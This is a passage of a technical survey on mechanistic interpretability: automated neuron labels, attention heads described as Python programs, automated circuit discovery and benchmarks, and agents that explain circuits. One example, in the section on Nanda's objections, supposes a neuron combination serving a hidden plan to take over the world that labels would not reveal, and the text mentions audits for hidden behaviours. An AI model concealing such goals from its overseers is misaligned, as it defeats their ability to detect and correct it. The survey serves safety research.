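In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion published by Goodfire on 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs called experts. They had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write the descriptions, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 had only read a fixed set of excerpts. (A later section covers such agents.) They then tested the descriptions in three ways.

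- **Detection.** A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy comparison, for the same reason that random excerpts were in 2023.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, as in 2023. The researchers then measured how far these predictions could repair the damage from removing the neuron. For strong activations, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired. If removing a neuron raised the model's prediction error by 0.10, and the best possible repair undid 0.08 of that, a 73% recovery would undo about 0.058.
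- **Writing new text.** Using the descriptions, a model wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation test is the most informative because, unlike correlation, it checks the description against what the neuron does for the network. Writing new text shows that the description contains something that activates the neuron, but the neuron might respond to other things as well.

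Tigges and colleagues also changed the definition of a neuron's meaning. For each firing, they traced which earlier components caused it and which later ones used the neuron's output, then grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". Passages about different subjects can therefore belong to the same mode if the network processes them similarly. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

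Their descriptions work best for strong activations, so it matters how much the network depends on weak ones. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts to zero for each token, the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000.

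The Goodfire figure also excludes a "shared expert" that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the required share to 12%. These results concern how many neurons matter at once, not whether each has one meaning. A follow-up test of the 90% claim is planned.

### Neel Nanda's objections

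Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

A loose definition is risky because a clever explainer can find a common thread in almost any list. The label "V shapes" is convincing because it predicted new cases, a test that a label summarising only known examples hasn't passed. Cammarata's essay gives a partial answer, which is that it matters little where one draws the line around "one thing" and that the more important question is why things share a neuron. That is reasonable, but it also makes the 90% figure less important. The modes in the companion paper are a better answer because they depend on measured connections and less on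 whether a person sees two topics as related.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) give some support for Cammarata's claim in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is narrower than Cammarata's claim because it doesn't cover how varied a neuron's activating inputs are.

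Nanda also objects that people may understand some of what a neuron does, but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In an example that Hindustan Times attributes to him, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Neither label would reveal this. Cammarata expects understanding to become easier as more of the network is mapped, because each explanation constrains those of neighbouring neurons. But with 286,000 neurons needed for a single token, there are far too many combinations to check one by one, and a high average score would not reveal a rare dangerous one.

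Incomplete labels can still be useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple search picked the neurons, partly by their automated labels. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. An imperfect label is less of a problem in an audit for hidden behaviours than in a safety guarantee, because the auditor can follow up a promising neuron with other tests.

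### Attention heads as Python functions

A label needs a simulator to turn it into numbers, and the simulator may misinterpret it, whereas a program produces numbers directly. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python functions that predict which tokens an attention head attends to. Each function takes only the text of a sentence and returns a grid of attention weights, with one row per token and each row adding up to 1.

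The explainer, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, received examples of a head's strongest attention weights on sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. It could use standard language software, for example to find the verb in a sentence. The researchers covered all 1,664 heads in four models: BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. The programs cost about $150 in total, or nine cents per head.

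To score a program, they compare its grid with the real one. In every cell they take the smaller of the two weights and the larger of the two, and divide the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones. This is the overlap score, or intersection over union. Suppose a head has the following weights for the invented sentence "Lily saw Tom", and the explainer's first program always looks at the first token:

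| Token | Real weights on Lily, saw, Tom | First program | Revised program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lily | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| saw | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 |
| Tom | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0.3 |

For the first program, the smaller weights add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4, and the larger ones to 1 + 1.2 + 1.4 = 3.6, so the score is 2.4/3.6, or 67%. This score means that 80% of the attention is in the right place, since 2.4 of the 3 units overlap. In most language models, the first row is always correct because the first token can attend only to itself.

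The explainer then gets one chance to improve the program. The researchers show it the sentences on which the program did best and worst, with the real and predicted weights. In the example, it might notice that tokens also look at themselves, and write:

```
def attention(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    grid = zeros(n, n)
    for i in range(n):
        grid[i][0] += 0.7      # look at the first token
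        grid[i][i] += 0.3      # look at the current token
    return grid
```

The smaller weights now add up to 2.8 and the larger ones to 3.2, so the score rises to 88%. Hayes and colleagues keep whichever version scores higher on sentences the explainer has not seen.

### A program written for another head

The researchers also tried every program on every head in the same model and recorded the best match. In the table, a head's "own" program is the one the explainer wrote from that head's data.

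| Model | Heads | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Own program, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 69% | 61% | 46% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | 67% | 28% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | not given | not given |

All of these are mean scores, and the main text and the appendix differ on two of them. Hayes and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to fit, but in their appendix they describe Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate compared with the close matches in GPT-2, so the trend is uncertain. BERT-base did worst, probably because its tokens can attend both forwards and backwards, which allows more complicated patterns. Some programs also included structure that the real heads did not have, such as a diagonal line of attention in a program for one BERT head.

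The program written for a head was the best match for that head in only about six of GPT-2's 144 heads and one of TinyLlama's 704. Choosing a program at random for each TinyLlama head would also give about one. Part of the reason may be that many programs are near-copies of one another, so a slightly different version of the same rule often scores higher. But TinyLlama's mean score rises from 28% to 67% when each head can be matched with programs written for other heads, which is too much for small variations to explain. The explainer produced programs for a variety of common attention patterns, and the search did most of the matching. A well-matched program can still describe a head accurately, but it should not count as evidence that the explainer understood that head's data.

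### Replacing heads that do little

Programs can also replace parts of the network. Hayes and colleagues replaced a head's attention weights with a program's grid while the model was running, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap scores. They measured the rise in perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 is like guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B.

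On six multiple-choice tests, the models did about as well as before with 30 to 40% of their heads replaced. Hayes and colleagues infer that their programs capture almost all of what these heads do. But each test had only 200 questions, so chance alone can move a score near 50% by about seven points in either direction.

A more serious problem is that the first heads to be replaced may contribute little to the model's output. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, often when no other token has useful information. Such a head is easy to describe with a program, so it gets a high score and is replaced early, but the model may also work well without the head.

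The programs should therefore be compared with removing the same heads altogether. On the multiple-choice tests, the two gave nearly the same results until about half of the heads had been replaced or removed in GPT-2, and about a third in TinyLlama. Up to those points, good test results don't show that the programs are right. On perplexity, a more sensitive measure, the programs did better than removal at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. So the programs preserve something useful, though for fewer heads than the 30 to 40% figure suggests.

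Hayes and colleagues also gave heads programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical rule for a head that looks at the first token. Perplexity had risen by more than 1,000% by the time 5 to 10% of heads had been replaced. This shows that a wrong pattern can do great harm, because it feeds misplaced information into the rest of the model. But removing the same heads did much less damage, so the result doesn't show that the right pattern was necessary.

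### When a component fires and what it adds

The programs describe which tokens a head attends to but not what information it copies from them. When Hayes and colleagues replaced a head's attention weights, the head's original weights still determined what information it moved. Two heads that attend to the previous token could have the same program even if one copies the token's identity and the other copies whether it is a verb.

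Neuron labels often have a similar gap. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, but its label usually describes only when it fires. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The automated label doesn't mention "John", so someone reading only the label would see no reason for the two subjects to share a neuron.

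Even a full description of every component would leave out how the components combine. For the two-neuron network that computes the absolute value, perfect labels would be "positive numbers" for neuron 1 and "negative numbers" for neuron 2. If the second output weight were −1 instead of 1, both neurons would fire as before, so the labels would still be perfect. But the network would return its input unchanged, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

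## Finding the circuit behind one behaviour automatically

A circuit shows which components work together, but Wang and colleagues had to find theirs by hand. To explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they worked backwards from the output. They first patched heads to find the ones that write the answer directly, which they called Name Mover Heads. After checking what these heads attend to, they searched for earlier heads that influence that attention, and then for heads that influence those. At every stage, a person chose the next experiment and interpreted the result.

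A program can take over the search. It needs a set of prompts that produce the behaviour and, for each one, a corrupted prompt with a different right answer. For example, the corrupted prompt might say that Mary gave the drink, which makes "John" the right answer. The program then looks for the edges that matter to the behaviour. An edge is a connection that carries one component's contribution to the input of a later component. Patching an edge changes that contribution and leaves the first component's other connections unchanged.

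### Testing one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It starts with the whole network and removes edges, working from the output back to the input:

1. Replace what an edge carries with what it carried on the corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how far the network's predictions move.
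3. If they move less than a chosen threshold, leave the edge patched for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Go on to the next edge.

The remaining edges form the circuit, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. In the best-known result, ACDC was tested on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the network's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. This showed that a program could reproduce part of a known circuit, but not that it would correctly identify an unknown one.

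ACDC is slow because every edge needs its own run of the network. The result can also depend on the order in which it tests the edges. If either of two heads can do a job alone, ACDC may remove the one it tests first, because the other still does the job. It then has to keep the second head.

### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy, replaces these tests with an estimate. It uses gradients, which training programs calculate anyway. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an activation changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all activations together. For an edge that carries a single number, the estimate is:

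```
estimated effect = (value on corrupted prompt - value on clean prompt) · gradient
```

If the edge carries a list of numbers, EAP does this for each number and adds up the results. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) points out that EAP needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many edges there are.

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one. The two-neuron network that computes the absolute value shows what happens when it doesn't. Suppose the clean input is 5 and the corrupted one is −3, and we patch only the edge from the input to neuron 1. Neuron 1 now receives −3 and outputs 0, so the network's output falls from 5 to 0. The true effect is −5. At the clean input, neuron 1's ReLU has a slope of 1, so the estimate is

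```
(-3 - 5) · 1 = -8
```

This is too large, because the output stops falling once neuron 1 reaches zero. The estimate for the edge to neuron 2 is worse. Patching that edge changes neuron 2's input from −5 to 3 and raises the output from 5 to 8, but the estimated effect is 0 because the gradient of a ReLU is 0 at −5. A method that keeps only high-scoring edges would discard this one.

The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the two inputs. With five points, the inputs to the network here would be −1.4, 0.2, 1.8, 3.4 and 5. Neuron 1 has a slope of 1 at four of these points and neuron 2 has a slope of 1 at one of them, so the average gradients are 0.8 and 0.2.

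| Edge | True effect | EAP | EAP-IG with five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to neuron 1 | −5 | −8 | −6.4 |
| Input to neuron 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.6 |

More points would bring the estimates closer to the true effects, at a higher cost.

The errors are substantial in language models too. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the linear estimate with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects in each combination, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the largest and smallest true effects. On the task with Mary and John, a head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names ranks 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, so a short list based on estimates could easily leave it out.

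Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to nonlinear steps later in the network, not to the patched component. They corrected for it by also measuring how fast the gradient changes, in several small steps along the path. With five steps, the error on the name task in GPT-2 small fell from 18% to 3%. On factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B, it fell only from 53% to 49%.

### Heads that cover for each other

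Even the exact effect of a component can be misleading about its role. When Wang and colleagues removed the Name Mover Heads, backup heads took over the copying. In *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), patching the Name Movers lowered the network's preference for the right name by only 0.14, while patching the backups lowered it by 0.74. Ranking heads by these numbers would put the backups above the heads that normally do the copying.

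The researchers then repeated the measurement while holding various later heads at their ordinary values, so that those heads could not compensate. The Name Movers' effect rose to 1.16, and the backups' effect was 0.60. A real model has too many combinations of heads to try them all, so the researchers built a program, JuntaLearner, that learns which sets of heads to patch together. It starts with large sets, which can reveal effects that no single head shows, and gradually shrinks them to find which heads matter.

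### How the replacement changes the score

Researchers usually score a circuit much as Wang and colleagues did, by ablating what lies outside it. A common formula is:

```
                 circuit - everything ablated
faithfulness = --------------------------------
               full network - everything ablated
```

For a language model, each term is again the score for the right answer minus the score for the wrong one. A result of 1 means this difference is the same for the circuit as for the full network. As before, this kind of faithfulness measures whether the circuit matches the network's performance, not whether it computes the answer in the same steps.

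Like the ablation of a single neuron, this score depends on the replacement value. Take the circuit that runs through neuron 1 of the absolute-value network, and give it the input 10. There are three reasonable ways to fill in neuron 2:

| Replacement value | Full network | Everything ablated | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Average activation (2.5) | 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
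| Activation on the input −5 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 2.0 |

The circuit and the input are the same in every row. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation also considerably altered the scores of published circuits for language models. They concluded that a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their 26 heads therefore applies to one kind of mean ablation, and another method could give a different number.

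The choice of corrupted prompt even affects what the task is. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give the example of a corrupted prompt in which a random name replaces one of the originals. The circuit then only has to rank "Mary" above a random name, which it could do by copying any name from the sentence, without identifying John as the one giving the drink.

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, deals with this by fixing one corrupted prompt for every test prompt and taking all replacement values from it. Using the same test for every method makes the methods comparable, but it doesn't show that the chosen ablation is the right one. Methods that used corrupted prompts to find their circuits did better than those that used averages, which Mueller and colleagues expected because the test also uses corrupted prompts.

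### Which method finds the best circuits

MIB also avoids having to choose a single circuit size. It measures faithfulness for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and plots faithfulness against circuit size. CPR is the area under this curve, so it is higher when circuits perform the task strongly. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so it increases when circuits depart from the full network's performance, even by performing the task better than the full network does. A method whose circuits matched the full network at every size would have a CPR of about 1 and a CMD of 0.

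The tasks are the Mary and John task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The four language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. In the 2025 results, the version of EAP-IG that moves the whole input from one prompt to the other did best on average, but simple EAP and a method that learns which edges to mask were competitive.

Exact patching of every edge was not the best method overall, which surprised the researchers. It had the best results on the name task in GPT-2 small but did badly on the same task in Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.49 compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG. MIB also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. In that model, exact patching ranked a true edge above a false one only 28% of the time, compared with 44% for random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples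 because it is so slow. They also note that it tests each edge separately, as the attribution methods do, and so can't predict what happens when many edges are removed at once.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition with eight new methods for finding circuits. Averaging the scores of several existing methods worked best for CPR. This achieved a CPR of 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team did especially well on CMD by discarding edges whose estimated effect was positive in some samples of the training data and negative in others.

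*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reported first place on the benchmark's official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method gives every edge a trainable score. At each training step it picks a random circuit size, mostly replaces the edges that score too low to fit, and adjusts the scores to preserve the right answer. This produces a single ranking of the edges, from which researchers can extract circuits of any size.

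But an average of 5.6 is far above 1. These circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full network does, presumably because they leave out components that work against that answer. They help locate the components that support an answer, but they poorly describe what the whole network does. Arora, Acharya and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because a large excess at one circuit size can hide a failure at another, and because large circuits dominate the score. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because the largest circuit in the test contains the whole network.

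The ranking of the methods depends on which score is used. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that, on the public part of the benchmark, JuntaLearner beats the Matryoshka circuits on CMD and on a test that removes the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. The ranking is not settled, because this result comes from one team, which compared the two methods on released circuits and a single run of its own program.

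### Attribution graphs

A circuit made of heads and whole MLP layers is coarse, because one MLP layer can do many unrelated jobs. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits through smaller units. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the language model's MLPs. At each layer, the transcoder converts the MLP's input into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It uses these features to predict what that MLP and later ones add to the residual stream. The language model with its MLPs replaced by the transcoder is called the replacement model.

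The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the method adds the missing part back. Suppose an MLP adds 2.0 to some number in the residual stream, and the two active features contribute 1.3 and 0.4 of it. The remaining 0.3 becomes an error node. Error nodes make the total correct for that prompt, but they can't be interpreted, so the graph doesn't explain the part of the computation that passes through them.

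The attribution graph links the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. Each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. To keep these contributions simple, the method treats the attention patterns as fixed, so the graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to those positions.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas were active on the path from "Dallas" to "Austin", which suggests that it worked in two steps. The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, so they don't show what a typical graph looks like.

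Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on the prompt about the war that began in 1711. The transcoder for GPT-2 small had 589,824 features and a token accuracy of 59%, which presumably means the full replacement model chose the same next token as GPT-2 that often. The graph led to features that respond to larger numbers, but the most influential one favoured late years whatever the starting year, so it could support 62 as the end of a war that began in 90. Another had an effect only for starting years between 6 and 14. The neurons that earlier researchers had found by hand followed the greater-than rule much more clearly.

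A likely reason for the difference is that the graph came from a single prompt. It can show how the network handled 1711, but not features that matter only for wars starting in 1780.

### Circuits made of neurons

Transcoders take a lot of training and introduce errors, so it would be simpler to use the network's own neurons. Researchers had mostly avoided this because neuron circuits seemed to need far too many neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the circuits seemed so large partly because of how people had measured them. Earlier comparisons used the output of an MLP layer, where the contributions of its neurons are already mixed together. Using the neurons' activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

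Changing the gradient calculation brought a further gain. For the prompt at hand, the method treats attention weights, normalisation and part of each neuron's activation function as constants. The remaining computation is simple enough for a single backward pass. In Llama-3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for "are" over "is" after "The parents", and ablating those neurons removed almost all of it. This matches what circuits made of learned features achieve, without needing a second network or error nodes.

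The researchers also repeated the Dallas question on the chat version of the model. Of the 257 neurons the method returned, they picked 23 with clear automated labels and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's answer as expected for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one.

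This is good evidence for the two-step account, because the labels predicted the results of new interventions. But it covers only the neurons the researchers selected, and the other 234 may do things that don't fit the account. Arora, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Training a network to have small circuits

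In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero, so each neuron could have only a few connections. They then pruned the trained networks down to the parts needed for simple tasks. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks with similar overall performance.

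One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal from that position. This is a complete procedure, which RASP can express as a select operation followed by an aggregate.

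Such networks take a lot of compute to train for what they can do. Gao and colleagues found that larger ones gave a better trade-off between ability and readability, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights was still difficult. Like MIPS and the Discrete Transformer, the approach doesn't explain networks that people already use.

### A list of parts for one kind of prompt

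For ordinary networks, these programs return a list of edges or neurons. The list for the name task might include every head in Wang and colleagues' circuit and still leave out the instruction "drop any name that occurs twice". The researchers worked out that instruction by studying what each class of heads attends to and copies.

The list also applies only to the prompts used to produce it. Given only positive inputs, ACDC would remove neuron 2 from the absolute-value network, just as a person who tested only positive numbers would overlook it.

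The parts of a circuit can also serve other behaviours. A head that copies names, for example, may well copy other words too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing ten heads for the name task in GPT-2 small could also damage the model's performance on other tasks.

Most tests so far use short prompts made from templates, partly because the methods need matching corrupted prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that corrupted prompts are much harder to write for natural text or for behaviour that takes several steps. Programs increasingly locate the parts of a circuit, but *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) observes that working out what those parts do still largely requires human analysis.

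## Agents that run experiments to explain a circuit

Once a program has located a circuit, someone still has to work out what each part does. An interpretability agent is a language model that tries to do this by choosing and running experiments on the target network. Unlike GPT-4 when it labelled neurons in 2023, an agent can write new inputs, change activations, and revise its guess if the results don't fit.

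Two earlier projects led up to this. FIND, a 2023 benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues, tested how well automated systems could describe functions without seeing their inner workings. In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced MAIA, an agent that studied neurons in image models by generating and editing images. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) credits MAIA with showing that an agent could design experiments itself and use the results to refine its hypotheses.

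### Explaining a circuit that counts x's

HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain) applies this approach to circuits in transformers. Its creators describe it in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026). HyVE receives a list of the circuit's components and five examples of the network's inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It then studies one component at a time:

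1. **Observe.** It writes and runs Python code that records the component's activations or attention pattern, without changing anything.
2. **Hypothesize.** It proposes a role for the component.
3. **Intervene.** It plans an ablation or a patch that should have a particular effect if the hypothesis is right, then runs it.
4. **Revise.** If the result contradicts the hypothesis or is ambiguous, it returns to step 2 with the rejected hypothesis on record.

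HyVE tries up to three hypotheses per component, with up to five attempts at each stage to get the code working. If none of the three hypotheses passes, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

One of the test circuits, frac_prevs, computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP layer marks every x with a 1 and every other token with a 0. An attention head in the next layer averages the marks up to the current position. For the input "x a x b":

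| | x | a | x | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark from the MLP layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average from the attention head | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Average if a patch changes the third mark to 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, HyVE found that the MLP layer's output for x was about 2.65 away from its outputs for other letters, which were at most 0.07 apart. It hypothesized that the layer detects x. To test this, it replaced the MLP output for an x with the output for another letter, as in the last row of the table, and then did the reverse. The patches had about 97% and 99% of the full effect, so HyVE accepted the hypothesis, which was correct.

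The attention head was harder to describe. An agent correctly said that the head computes a running fraction, but wrongly said that it attends more to x's than to other tokens. It attends equally to every token so far. If it gave the x in "x a" twice as much weight as the a, the fraction would come out as 2/3 instead of 1/2. Reading the attention weights would have exposed the mistake. The agent had planned to replace the head's output with its average and see how the network's answers changed. This can show that the head matters, but it could not have exposed the mistake, because the head would matter under either description.

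### 84 circuits with known answers

AgenticInterpBench, the benchmark that contains frac_prevs, has 84 circuits with 163 labelled components, about two per circuit on average and ten in the largest. The networks come from InterpBench, a collection by Gupta and colleagues, who started with transformers that Tracr had compiled from RASP programs. They then trained new transformers to respond to swapped activations in the same way as the compiled ones, with a penalty for any contribution from outside the circuit. The new weights resemble those of ordinary networks, but the researchers still know which component computes which variable of the program.

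HyVE's creators used this ground truth to write a short description of each component and to assign it one of five roles:

- An **indicator** detects a property of a token.
- A **mapper** transforms a single value, for example by looking it up in a table.
- A **combiner** merges two or more values.
- An **aggregator** summarises several positions, for example as a count or an average.
- A **router** copies information from one position to another.

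HyVE was run with four language models. Two of these, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also served as judges. Each judge graded every description as wrong, partly correct or correct, and the lower of the two grades was used. On a sample, these grades agreed well with those of human raters.

| Language model | Right role | Description score | Right task | Code ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
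| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 59% | 83% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 58% | 75% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 46% | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 25% | 62% |

The results in the first column are less impressive than they look. In this benchmark, every attention head is an aggregator or a router, and every MLP layer has one of the other three roles. Calling every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a mapper would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%, without running any experiments. Qwen3-Coder did only slightly better.

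An agent can also identify the task without understanding the circuit, because it is given five examples of inputs and outputs. HyVE's instructions tell it to favor the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. The researchers also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, using the same Claude model but no prescribed procedure. It identified as many tasks as HyVE (77%), although it intervened on the network in only 15 cases and never loaded the network in four. The description score is therefore the most informative of the three, and the best models earned just under 60% of the points available on it.

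### Where the runs failed

The stronger models rarely failed for lack of a sensible hypothesis. One of the researchers checked 17 components by hand and found that 16 of the 17 hypotheses from each of the three proprietary models followed fully from the agent's own observations. Seven of Qwen3-Coder's hypotheses did. That model tended to add details it had not observed, such as a rule about positions.

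Most failures came when the agents tested their hypotheses. GPT-5.4's experiment plans received the highest average rating, 1.71 out of 2, but almost half of its attempts to run code failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code nearly always ran, but its plans averaged only 1.24 because they often tested a hypothesis indirectly or in part. Common coding errors included matrices of the wrong shape, misuse of library functions and positions off by one because of the marker at the start of the input. The ranking of the plans is uncertain because it is based on only 17 components and the two human raters agreed only moderately.

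When the researchers ran HyVE without its intervention stage, description scores fell from 58% to 51% for Claude, 59% to 53% for Gemini, and 46% to 45% for GPT-5.4. Most of the score therefore comes from observation and an educated guess. But when a circuit's correct description is unknown, a user couldn't tell a good guess from a bad one without an intervention.

### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

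The benchmark's circuits are much smaller and tidier than those in language models, so HyVE's creators also tried HyVE on an ordinarily trained model, Llama-3-8B. They chose a circuit that one of them had helped to discover, which the model uses to complete sums of the form "A+B+C=". They selected ten components and worked out the reference answers with their own experiments on 99 sums that the model gets right.

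Five of the components are attention heads that carry the numbers to the final position, where the model produces the answer. One head carries A, one carries B, and three can carry C:

| Heads silenced | Share of sums still correct |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| The head for A | 19% |
| The head for B | 37% |
| The main head for C | 75% |
| The first backup for C | 98% |
| The main head and the first backup for C | 41% |
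| All three heads for C | 12% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 first guessed that the second backup head was a main carrier of C. It rejected this guess because accuracy did not drop when HyVE removed that head alone. It then proposed that the head was a backup, and accuracy fell sharply when HyVE removed it together with the other two heads. A single round of guessing and testing would have led to the wrong conclusion or to none.

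Four of the later components were included as a trap. Their outputs point towards the right answer under the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation directly into a next-token prediction, but removing any one of them makes almost no difference. Claude described eight of the ten components correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got one right and seven wrong, often because it treated a signal from the logit lens as proof that a component caused the answer. Gemini had the best description score on the benchmark, so a high score there did not predict success on this circuit.

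### Agents compared with published research

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues tested agents on six published circuits that human researchers had already explained in real language models. These included the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small and a 64-head circuit in LLaMA-7B that tracks which object is in which box.

The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, could look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens and patch activations. It could also write its own prompts for these experiments. On the Mary and John task, for example, it tried sentences about companies instead of people. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component. A second system used the same language model but received a fixed set of experimental results and explained the component in a single pass. GPT-5 then matched every explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit.

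The agent did no better overall than the single pass. Both came fairly close to the published explanations but usually did not match them perfectly. This result may reflect the test as much as the agents. GPT-5 had only two to seven published descriptions to choose from for each circuit, so it could match even a vague explanation to the right one. The score also does not measure whether a system ruled out alternatives, which the single-pass system could not do.

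The published answers are not always right either. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of general text and found that, excluding the start marker, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The original label came from the Mary and John task, so it may still fairly describe the head's role there. But an agent that reported the head's inconsistency would lose points for disagreeing with the label.

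### Remembering the answer

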